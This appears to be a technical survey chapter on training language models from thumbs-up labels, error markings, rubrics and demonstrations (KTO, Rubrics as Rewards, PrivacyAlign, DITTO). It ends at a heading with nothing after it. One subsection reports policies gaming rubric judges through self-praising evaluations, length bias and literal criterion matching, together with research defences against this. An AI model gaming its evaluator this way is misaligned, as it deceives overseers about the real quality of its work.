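A thumbs up or down is a rating with only two values. The best-known method for training a policy on such labels is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain gains and losses.

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by its distance $d$ from a reference point $z_0$, such as the money they already have. Outcomes above the reference point are gains, valued at $d^{\alpha}$, and outcomes below it are losses, valued at $-\lambda d^{\alpha}$.

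In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, the median person had $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these values, winning \$100 is worth about 58 and losing \$100 about −130, which explains why most people refuse to bet \$100 on a fair coin. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, a second \$100 matters less than the first.

Ethayarajh and colleagues turn this into a loss function for language models in four steps:

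1. The outcome is no longer a sum of money but $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which measures how much likelier the response has become since training began. Multiplied by $\beta$, this is DPO's implied score $s_\theta$.
2. A logistic curve replaces the power $\alpha$, which makes training numerically unstable. The logistic curve also flattens out for large gains and large losses.
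3. Two weights replace the loss-aversion factor $\lambda$. Desirable responses get $\lambda_D$ and undesirable ones get $\lambda_U$.
4. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average log ratio of the policy's own responses.

The value of a labeled response is then

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta z_0 - s_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

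and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

where $\lambda_y$ is the weight that applies to the response and only keeps the loss from going negative. The formula never refers to a second response.

Suppose one user gives reply A a thumbs up and another user, who never saw A, gives reply B a thumbs down. Both weights are 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. At the start, every log ratio and $z_0$ are 0, so each reply has a value of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. Later in training, A's log ratio has risen to 15, B's has fallen to −5, and $z_0$ is 5. A's value is now $\sigma(1.5 - 0.5) \approx 0.73$, and B's is $\sigma(0.5 + 0.5) \approx 0.73$. The loss on each has fallen to 0.27.

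Now suppose the policy's responses had all gained as much as A, so that $z_0$ was also 15. A's value would be back at 0.5. Because of the reference point, a desirable response counts as a gain only if it has gained more than the policy's typical response.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO estimates it from a small batch of examples by matching each prompt with the response to another prompt, averaging the log ratios and replacing a negative average with 0. The landlord's request might be matched with an essay on data structures. This estimate is biased but takes little compute. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant at each step, so it affects only how strongly each labeled response changes the policy.

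### Setting the two weights

Users may click one button much more often than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 2,000 thumbs up, 500 thumbs down and $\lambda_D = 1$, $\lambda_U$ should be between about 2.7 and 4. For a task such as preventing toxic text, where avoiding bad responses matters most, they suggest a ratio below 1.

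This advice fits poorly with prospect theory. In the theory, the median person weighs losses more than twice as heavily as gains, while the recommended setting gives desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. The researchers also say that people almost certainly value text differently from money. The better evidence for the loss function is that changing its shape made results worse. Removing the reference point lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, by 4.0 percentage points, and replacing the curve with the one in DPO lowered it by 11.0.

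### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the methods on the same data by splitting each preference pair into two separate examples, labeling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. This discards the information about which responses were paired, so one might expect KTO to do worse.

KTO usually did as well as DPO or better. The experiments used models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared the models' responses with those in the fine-tuning data. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO were about equal. Without fine-tuning, KTO won more often than DPO on the three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The smaller Pythia models showed no significant difference. Models trained with DPO without fine-tuning also wrote much longer responses that included invented conversations, while those trained with KTO did not.

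In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 53.5% on the math test GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. The scores differed by less than one point on a general knowledge test and on a programming test.

Two experiments removed the pairing. In one, the team randomly discarded 90% of the desirable responses, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still beat one trained with DPO on the full dataset. In the other, the team kept one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which left 28% of the data. KTO then won 63.1% of comparisons with the fine-tuning data and DPO won 60.0%, each with a margin of error of nearly four points, so this result shows only that KTO did about as well as DPO.

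The experiment created an imbalance by dropping desirable responses at random, but in real feedback users choose when to click, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The labels also came originally from people who had compared two responses, so these experiments test a loss function more than a way of collecting feedback.

### When DPO should do better

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better than KTO on preference data with little noise and few contradictions, because the two losses differ in how they treat examples that the policy gets badly wrong. The table shows how strongly an example affects the implied score. For DPO, the first column is the gap between the preferred response and the other. For KTO, it is how far a desirable response is above the reference point, with $\lambda_D = 1$.

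| Gap | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO updates the model most on the examples it gets most wrong, while KTO barely updates on them. KTO's approach helps when a user clicked the wrong button, but the model may never learn from examples that are correctly labeled but hard. The KTO paper suggests reducing this risk with a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

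The KTO paper also proves that when people's labels contradict each other, DPO can leave the less popular reply more likely. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under DPO makes the odds of A against B $(0.6/0.4)^{10} \approx 58$ times what they were under the reference policy. If B started out more than 58 times as likely as A, it remains more likely. For emails of 100 tokens, B starts out that far ahead if its tokens are on average about 4% more likely than A's. A KTO update shifts probability toward A in this situation, but DPO also increases A's odds, and the proof doesn't show that A ends up more likely than B under KTO.

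### Tests since 2025

Later work gives less reason to expect single-response losses to beat DPO on paired data. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each method separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates in their main comparisons. The advantages over DPO that earlier papers reported often disappeared, and every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The results depended most on whether a loss compared two responses or treated each one separately.

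Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, but APO-Zero, one of the weaker group, has the same form as KTO with equal weights and the reference point fixed at 0. They trace the difference to biases specific to each prompt. On an easy prompt, for example, both replies may be good. DPO only has to rank the winner above the loser, while a single-response loss also has to treat the loser as bad. Someone who had judged the losing reply alone might have given it a thumbs up, so a dataset of pairs puts single-response methods at a disadvantage.

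This problem doesn't arise with computer code, because a program passes or fails its tests regardless of what other programs do. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with KTO and DPO on the same pool of solutions. In one set of runs, KTO was ahead on five of seven scores and DPO on the other two, never by more than 1.2 percentage points. DPO needs a passing and a failing solution to the same problem, whereas KTO can also learn from problems where all attempts passed or all failed.

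The age of the responses may matter more than the choice between DPO and KTO. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on fresh responses from the current policy and on older ones from other models. Under both losses, win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with fresh responses. The team closed the gap by regularly updating the reference policy and limiting the influence of any token's probability ratio, although this failed when the older responses were too unlikely under the model. A reward model supplied all the labels. Thumbs up or down from users have the advantage of usually rating responses that the current model has just written.

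Researchers still use KTO where pairs are hard to get. *ToolRec* (2026) applies it to suggesting queries for assistants that run on a phone or other device, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends it to models that don't write one token at a time.

None of these experiments compared language models trained on single-response judgments with models trained on pairwise judgments when people spent the same number of hours on each. A developer choosing between the formats would most want to see that comparison.

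Feedback from real users is also hard to interpret because most people never click anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's response. The researchers chose it because its meaning is clear, it is common enough to use at scale, and it correlates with whether users stay. But a response without a heart may be bad, or the user may have found it useful and left without reacting.

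## Judging parts and criteria: fine-grained labels and rubrics

Suppose the email to the landlord is a page long and has a wrong date in the second sentence and an excellent last paragraph. A thumbs down, or a preference for another email, doesn't show which sentence was at fault. In RLHF, a response is scored only after its last token, and the learning algorithm has to infer from many such scores which of several hundred tokens raised or lowered the score. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. People can make it easier by judging a response piece by piece or against separate criteria.

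### Marking the errors in an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people mark errors in paragraph-length answers to factual questions. The model was small even for its time. But the same workers also compared answers, and both tasks took about the same time, so the study comes close to comparing error labels with pairwise labels for equal hours of work.

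For each question, workers read one answer alongside passages from Wikipedia and marked three kinds of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support
- missing information, judged for the answer as a whole

In the other task, workers compared four answers to each question, which makes six pairs. These six comparisons took about 6 minutes, as did marking up one answer. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

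Two workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they usually agreed on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant (83% of the time), whether a sentence contained a factual error (92%) and whether an answer was complete (85%). The researchers therefore reduced the marked spans to yes-or-no labels on sentences or parts of sentences.

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives each part of a sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one, and the factual model does the same for whole sentences. The completeness model scores the entire answer. It still uses the pairwise loss from RLHF, on pairs derived from the completeness labels.

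The three scores enter training at different positions. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the token, $s_t$ is the text before it, $T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$-th piece that reward model $k$ judges, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. The second term is the usual KL penalty.

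The paper illustrates this with a two-sentence answer about boiling water at high altitude. Both sentences are relevant, but only the second is true. With weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness, the first sentence gets a reward of $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ and the second gets $0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1$. Ordinary RLHF would give the whole answer a single reward at the end, which is −0.35 in the illustration.

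### Whether the position of the reward matters

A second experiment tested position almost by itself. The task was to continue text from the web without becoming toxic, and an existing toxicity classifier supplied every score. One policy received a single score at the end. The other received a score after each sentence for how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. If $P_j$ is the toxicity after $j$ sentences, those scores add up to

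$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (P_{j-1} - P_j) = P_0 - P_n$$

This is the same final score, apart from a constant. The policy with sentence-level rewards still ended with an average toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the other policy and 0.192 before training. Its text was also more fluent. The researchers tuned the KL penalty separately for each policy, so the position of the reward may not explain the whole difference.

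### Marked errors against comparisons

On 200 test questions, the policy trained on marked errors made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the one trained on comparisons. Training on comparisons made relevance worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning. Workers judged the first policy's answers more complete than the second's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%.

The detailed labels reduced the errors that people had marked, but the evidence that they produced better answers overall is weak. Workers preferred the policy trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases and the other policy in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. That is 61 wins to 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

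The experiment may also understate the value of comparisons. The reward model trained on them correctly predicted only 57.2% of held-out preferences, while the completeness model correctly predicted 70.9% of its own pairs. All four answers to each question came from the same model, so many pairs were probably near-ties. Six minutes spent on better-chosen pairs might have improved the policy more.

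Another difficulty with separate scores is that somebody has to choose their weights. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer length rose from 75 to 110. The share of sentences without a predicted factual error rose from 76% to 86%, and the share of relevant text fell from 64% to 43%. The error labels don't show which of these policies is best, because nobody asked the workers how to weigh irrelevant text against factual errors. A person who picks the better of two answers makes that trade-off implicitly.

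### A rubric as a weighted checklist

The three error types suit factual questions, but a story or a medical consultation needs a different list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for every prompt. A language model acting as judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

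Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria for avoiding known pitfalls have a weight of 0.9.

One prompt in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows scores for two imaginary responses. The first calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it. The second recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

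| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Cautious dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the arithmetic | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit (a measure of acidity) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
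| Score | 5.3 | 2.4/5.3 = 0.45 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

The risky response scores almost as well as the cautious one, and with equal weights they would tie. The instructions for writing these rubrics describe a response as invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but with a weighted sum, a response that met every criterion except the dose would still score 0.81.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed sum, perhaps because a judge can treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying. The weights seem to have mattered little. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, removing the importance labels changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so leaving out criteria did more harm than weighting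 them crudely.

Dividing by the total weight gives every prompt the same maximum score of 1, so a perfect email to a landlord scores as high as a perfect answer about a dangerous dose. Rubrics can show why one response is better than another, but in this form they don't show how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another, which Whitfill and Slocum wanted to measure with prices.

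### What the rubrics were tested against

The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. These are the HealthBench scores on 1,000 held-out prompts, with the type of reward as the main difference:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
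| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped whether or not a reference answer was available. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favors policies trained on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric method beat the plain rating by a relative 7%. The experiment shows that rubrics improve a model's judgments, but not whether they work better than people's pairwise labels, because none of the baselines was a reward model trained on human comparisons.

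Models generated much of the data. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science prompts, using reference answers from experts or stronger models. Human knowledge can enter such a rubric only through the reference answer or through what the model had already learned. The physicians' rubrics contained new human judgments but performed no better than the model-written ones.

Developers can apply a person's criterion to every later response to the same prompt, which is one advantage it has over a comparison. They can also distill rubrics from an expert's comments on responses, as a later section describes.

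### Satisfying the judge without writing better

Any learned reward can be over-optimized, and a rubric is no exception. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the judge's bias, for instance toward long or flattering responses, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Suppose two emails have true qualities of 0.7 and 0.6, and the judge's liking for length adds 0.2 to the second. The worse email now wins, 0.8 to 0.7. Asking the judge ten times and averaging would shrink the noise but leave the bias, and training would go on rewarding length.

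*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations to fool the judge. A policy writing to the landlord might add a line saying the email clearly states the deadline. Policies can also exploit gaps in the rubric. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they learn to satisfy the literal wording of each criterion while the response as a whole gets worse.

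*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, a defense that adds little overhead. The same remaining criteria apply to all responses to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable, but the policy can't rely on any one criterion. Near-duplicate criteria can be dropped together, since otherwise the remaining one would still reward the same behavior. Dropout makes existing criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add missing ones. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty rubrics before training.

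### Human notes on privacy

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected something closer to a rubric, grounded in people's reactions to real responses. *PrivacyAlign* covers AI agents that can read a user's email, files and calendar, and must decide what to share when they write to someone else. The dataset has 1,350 pairs of responses to invented scenarios and 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

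In one scenario, an aid worker asks for an email telling a logistics officer which households need extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. One response sends exactly that. The other adds medical notes about malnutrition. Each annotation contains:

- a preference between the two responses
- a yes-or-no label for whether each response leaks sensitive information
- a yes-or-no label for whether each omits something useful
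- a description of anything leaked or omitted
- a written reason for the preference

The annotator in this case preferred the first response, marked the second as a leak, listed the medical details, and explained that the first response shared "only operational data."

The specific labels were no more consistent than the preferences. Two annotators agreed on 78.1% of preferences, 78.4% of leak labels and 75.8% of omission labels. Annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting anything, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree on omissions about 72% of the time ($0.165^2 + 0.835^2$), nearly as often as the annotators did. The annotators also hadn't seen the files and messages the agent had read, so they could hardly notice a useful fact that both responses left out.

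The researchers turned the annotations into a reward in two ways. In the first, a language model judge reads all the annotations for a prompt before comparing new responses to that prompt. In the second, a reward model trained on the preferences and leak labels compares responses without seeing any annotations. In both, the policy writes four responses, and each one's reward is its average margin over the other three. A penalty discourages very short responses, because the policy could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

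The table gives the results on 200 test scenarios. A clean response neither leaks nor omits.

| Policy | Reward | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 63.0% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| | Trained reward model | 35.1% | 60.1% | 25.8% |
| | Judge with annotations | 40.8% | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| | Trained reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
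| | Judge with annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| | Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| | Judge with annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The judge with annotations gave the highest clean rate for all three policies. The trained reward model greatly reduced leaks, but partly because the policies withheld useful information. That isn't surprising, since the researchers considered the omission labels too sparse to learn from and left them out of the reward model's training data.

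This makes it hard to tell why the judge did better. It had the omission labels, the descriptions and the reasons, as well as notes on the very prompt it was judging. Tamber and colleagues don't report runs that remove these one at a time, so we don't know how much the written reasons add to the labels. The human notes as a whole were needed, because the policy got worse when the untrained model judged without any annotations.

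The test may also favor the judge with annotations, because the two models that scored the final responses also read human annotations in much the same way. Some evidence suggests that reading annotations makes the scoring more accurate. The researchers labeled 60 responses for leaks themselves, and model judges' chance-corrected agreement with those labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when the judges could read annotations on the other response in the pair. The human annotators' majority vote reached 0.62.

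For a developer, the larger difference may be the cost of annotation. The judge needs human notes on every training prompt, at least two sets in this dataset, while a trained reward model can score responses to prompts that nobody has annotated.

### Qualities that are hard to write down

A reader can find an email stiff without being able to say which sentence makes it so, and a criterion that nobody can state won't appear in a rubric. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, therefore combined a rubric with an overall rating. GPT-5 writes the rubric from the prompt alone, and a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met. The judge separately rates the whole response. If the prompt contains requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, code checks them. With all scores between 0 and 1, the reward is

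$$R = \frac{s_{\text{rubric}} + s_{\text{code}} + \alpha\, s_{\text{overall}}}{2 + \alpha}$$

The weight $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 during training, on the theory that overall ratings distinguish responses less well once most responses are good. The researchers didn't test other schedules.

They first checked how well each part ranks responses on RewardBench 2, using two models as judges.

| Score used | Qwen3.5-35B judge | Qwen3-30B judge |
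|---|---|---|
| Overall rating only | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| Rubric, overall rating and code | 85.1 | 78.1 |

The weaker judge did better with a rubric than with an overall rating, while the stronger judge did worse with the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that rubrics helped small judges most. For both judges, combining the rubric with the overall rating beat using either alone, so the overall rating captured something the rubrics left out.

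Weng and colleagues also compared their reward with an existing reward model trained on preference pairs, by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each. The rubric experiments of 2025 had not made this comparison. IFEval and IFBench test whether a response follows explicit instructions, and WritingBench tests writing.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
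| Preference reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric, overall rating and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The advantage over the preference model was large on IFEval, where the requirements are easy to list. On writing, the preference model beat the rubric alone and came within 0.6 points of the full combination, despite having 8 billion parameters to the rubric judge's 35 billion. Pairwise labels appear to be most competitive where people would struggle to name their criteria.

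The study included only a small human evaluation, in which three non-experts compared 150 pairs of responses, one from the policy before training with the combined reward and one from after. By majority vote, they preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the untrained one in 8.7%, with no clear winner in the rest. Training clearly helped, but the untrained policy is a weak baseline. The annotators didn't compare the combined reward's policy with the one trained on the preference model, so the close result on writing depends on GPT-4.1's WritingBench grades.

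## Learning from a handful of demonstrations: DITTO

People who can't explain why an email sounds stiff can often rewrite it in the style they want, and a model can learn from what they write. InstructGPT's training used thousands of these demonstrations. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) tried to adapt a model to one person with fewer than ten. Their method, DITTO, assumes each demonstration is better than anything the model would write for the same prompt. It can therefore pair the demonstration with any of the model's responses, label the demonstration as preferred, and train on these pairs with DPO without asking anyone to compare responses.

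### The training loop

Suppose the tenant supplies seven emails, including the one to the landlord. With the settings from the paper, DITTO works as follows:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on the seven emails produces a starting policy, which also becomes the reference model. This step stops early, before the policy memorizes the emails.
2. The policy writes ten responses to each of the seven prompts.
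3. The program ranks the demonstrations above all the responses, and newer responses above older ones.
4. DPO trains the policy for ten steps, with about 24 pairs in each batch.
5. The loop returns to step 2. A full run has 40 training steps, so the policy writes four sets of responses.

With $E$ for the demonstrations and $R_1$ to $R_4$ for the four sets of responses, the final ranking is

$$E \succ R_4 \succ R_3 \succ R_2 \succ R_1$$

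Once older responses exist, 70% of each batch consists of "online" pairs, in which a demonstration is preferred to a response from the latest round. Another 20% are "replay" pairs, in which a demonstration is preferred to an older response, so that the policy doesn't revert to earlier behavior. Both kinds lower the probability of everything except the seven emails, which encourages overfitting. In the last 10%, a newer response is preferred to an older one, so that text other than the emails can also be the preferred response.

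With seven demonstrations and ten responses per prompt, the first round has 70 pairs. By the fourth round there are 280 responses, each paired with a demonstration. Responses from different checkpoints can also be paired with each other. Four checkpoints give $6 \times 100 = 600$ such pairs per prompt, or 4,200 across the seven prompts. That makes 4,480 possible pairs, of which a run draws about 960, counting repeats. The extra pairs give the policy many examples of responses that fall short of the demonstrations, but all their information about the tenant comes from the seven emails and one assumption.

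The ranking only has to hold on average, so some individual pairs can be wrong. Shaikh and colleagues also assume that the policy improves from round to round, which they can't guarantee. In their tests, performance dipped by about 3% in the second round before rising again.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) applies the same shortcut outside language, to chip design. It breaks an expert's finished chip layout into single placements and treats each one as better than a random legal position for the same component. This is a fairly safe assumption because a random position on a chip is seldom a good one.

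### Whether the model can surpass its examples

Supervised fine-tuning can at best reproduce the demonstrations, while DITTO rewards whatever distinguishes them from the model's own responses. If the tenant's emails are shorter and blunter than the model's, DITTO trains the model to write shorter, blunter emails, which may end up even shorter and blunter than the tenant's.

Shaikh and colleagues derive a condition under which the result is better than the demonstrations. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true reward after subtracting the KL penalty, $J^*$ that highest value, $\hat\pi$ the policy that DITTO produces, and $\bar r_E$ the average true reward of the demonstrations. The trained policy earns more than $\bar r_E$ on average if

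$$J^* - \bar r_E \;>\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For example, with $\beta = 0.05$, $J^* = 1$ and $\bar r_E = 0.8$, a trained policy might have a divergence of 6 from the best policy and 4 from the reference. The left side of the condition is then 0.2 and the right side is 0.1, so the condition holds, and the policy's average reward is $1 - 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9$. If its divergence from the best policy were 12 instead of 6, its average reward would be 0.6.

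The condition follows from rearranging the training objective, and a developer can't check it without knowing the true reward. It also fits poorly with DITTO's main assumption. If the tenant's emails were the best possible, no policy could surpass them, so the result matters only when the demonstrations could be better. But then pairs that always rank the demonstrations first may teach the policy some mistakes.

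### Imitating twenty authors

The first experiment tested how well models could imitate the writing of ten students (emails and blog posts) and ten journalists (news articles). For each author, the team trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on seven texts. GPT-4 then read a text by that author and chose which of two methods' outputs resembled it more. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other six.

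| Method | Students | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, task only | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, seven texts in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, task only | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4, seven texts in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| SPIN (described below) | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

DITTO's win rate averaged 77.09% against all opponents, including models that had never seen the author's writing, so this figure is not its win rate against fine-tuning alone. SFT averaged about 65%, so turning the demonstrations into pairs added about 12 points. On the students' texts, DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with the same seven texts in its prompt was not statistically significant.

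GPT-4 judged style reasonably well, correctly telling one student's writing from another's on the same topic about 82% of the time. But it judged only style, so a sample that imitated a reporter convincingly could win despite factual errors. In the news task, where a model receives the opening of an article and has to invent the rest, one DITTO sample describes Ryutaro Hashimoto, Japan's prime minister at the time, as the finance minister.

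### Sixteen people and their own emails

The second experiment used sixteen human judges, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting language models. Each chose four email-writing tasks and wrote two demonstrations for each of two of them. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and typically changed nearly half of it. For example, one participant replaced a polite recommendation of *Inception* with an email headed "WTF even happens in Tenet?"

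Participants then judged emails for their other two tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the demonstrations in its prompt, 46.9% with a prompt the participant had written and refined, and 27.3% with the task alone. Even experienced users had trouble describing the style they wanted, which is a reason to ask for examples instead of criteria.

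The 320 judgments covered every pairing of the five methods, so each method took part in 128. DITTO won 88 of its judgments and SFT won 71, a statistically significant difference. However, each method contributed only 32 emails, and a single good email could win four times.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Shaikh and colleagues changed one part of DITTO at a time and repeated the test on the students' texts.

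| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No pairs between checkpoints | 68.1% |
| No replay pairs | 63.6% |
| All responses sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated during training | 45.8% |

Fresh responses matter far more than the pairs between checkpoints. The largest drop came from updating the reference model, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The DPO loss suggests how this could happen, because its implied scores are relative to the reference model. With a fixed reference, the demonstrations keep the gains they made in earlier rounds, so training favors them less strongly as those gains add up. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets every score to zero, and training favors the demonstrations at full strength again. At $\beta = 0.05$, a score gap of 1 requires multiplying the odds of the demonstration against the response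 by $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million. Repeating that every round with only seven demonstrations could easily lead the policy to memorize them.

The first few demonstrations helped most. Compared with training on one demonstration, the win rate was 5% higher with two, 12% higher with three and 15% higher with seven. These results depend on a model that already follows instructions. When the team started from a version of Mistral without instruction training, fine-tuning on the demonstrations won only about 10% of comparisons against DITTO.

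The number of demonstrations needed also varies by task. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) generates preference pairs automatically for robots. Cutting the training demonstrations from 120 to 40 barely changed the results on two tasks but lowered the score on a third from 72.0 to 56.7.

### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues also claim that demonstrations are "an order of magnitude more sample-efficient" than pairwise labels. The evidence comes from a single person, one of the paper's authors, who wrote four demonstrations and labeled 500 pairs of responses. The demonstrations were emails, two inviting lab members out for ice cream and two telling students that there would be no seminar. The team trained one model on the four emails with DITTO and others on up to 500 comparisons with ordinary DPO, then compared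 the models on 20 pairs of outputs.

In one version, the labeled responses came from the original Mistral model, and even 500 comparisons brought the DPO model no closer to DITTO. One of the demonstrations ends "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone." If neither response in a pair sounds like that, choosing the better one provides little information about what the person wants. In the other version, the responses came from a model already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations. These comparisons helped, but 500 were not enough to match DITTO.

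That is a factor of over 125 in the number of labels. The paper doesn't report how long either task took, so we can't tell how much of a person's time DITTO saves. Wu and colleagues' workers needed about 15 minutes to write a paragraph-length factual answer and a minute to compare two. At those rates, the four demonstrations would take an hour and the 500 comparisons more than eight. This would support the claim, but the ratio of writing time to comparison time could be quite different for short, informal emails.

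The experiment also gave DITTO an advantage unrelated to demonstrations. DITTO trained on fresh responses from the current policy, while DPO used a fixed set. In the earlier test, sampling all of DITTO's responses at the start lowered its score by 13 points. Asghari and colleagues needed only a tenth of the usual number of comparisons with a system that, among other changes, kept the comparisons up to date. A fairer test would let the person compare the current policy's responses throughout training, and would involve more than one person and more than 20 pairs of outputs.

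DITTO still trains on comparisons, but people no longer supply them. Because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, DITTO can learn from seven emails how the tenant likes to write, but not how much improving one email matters relative to improving another.

### SPIN

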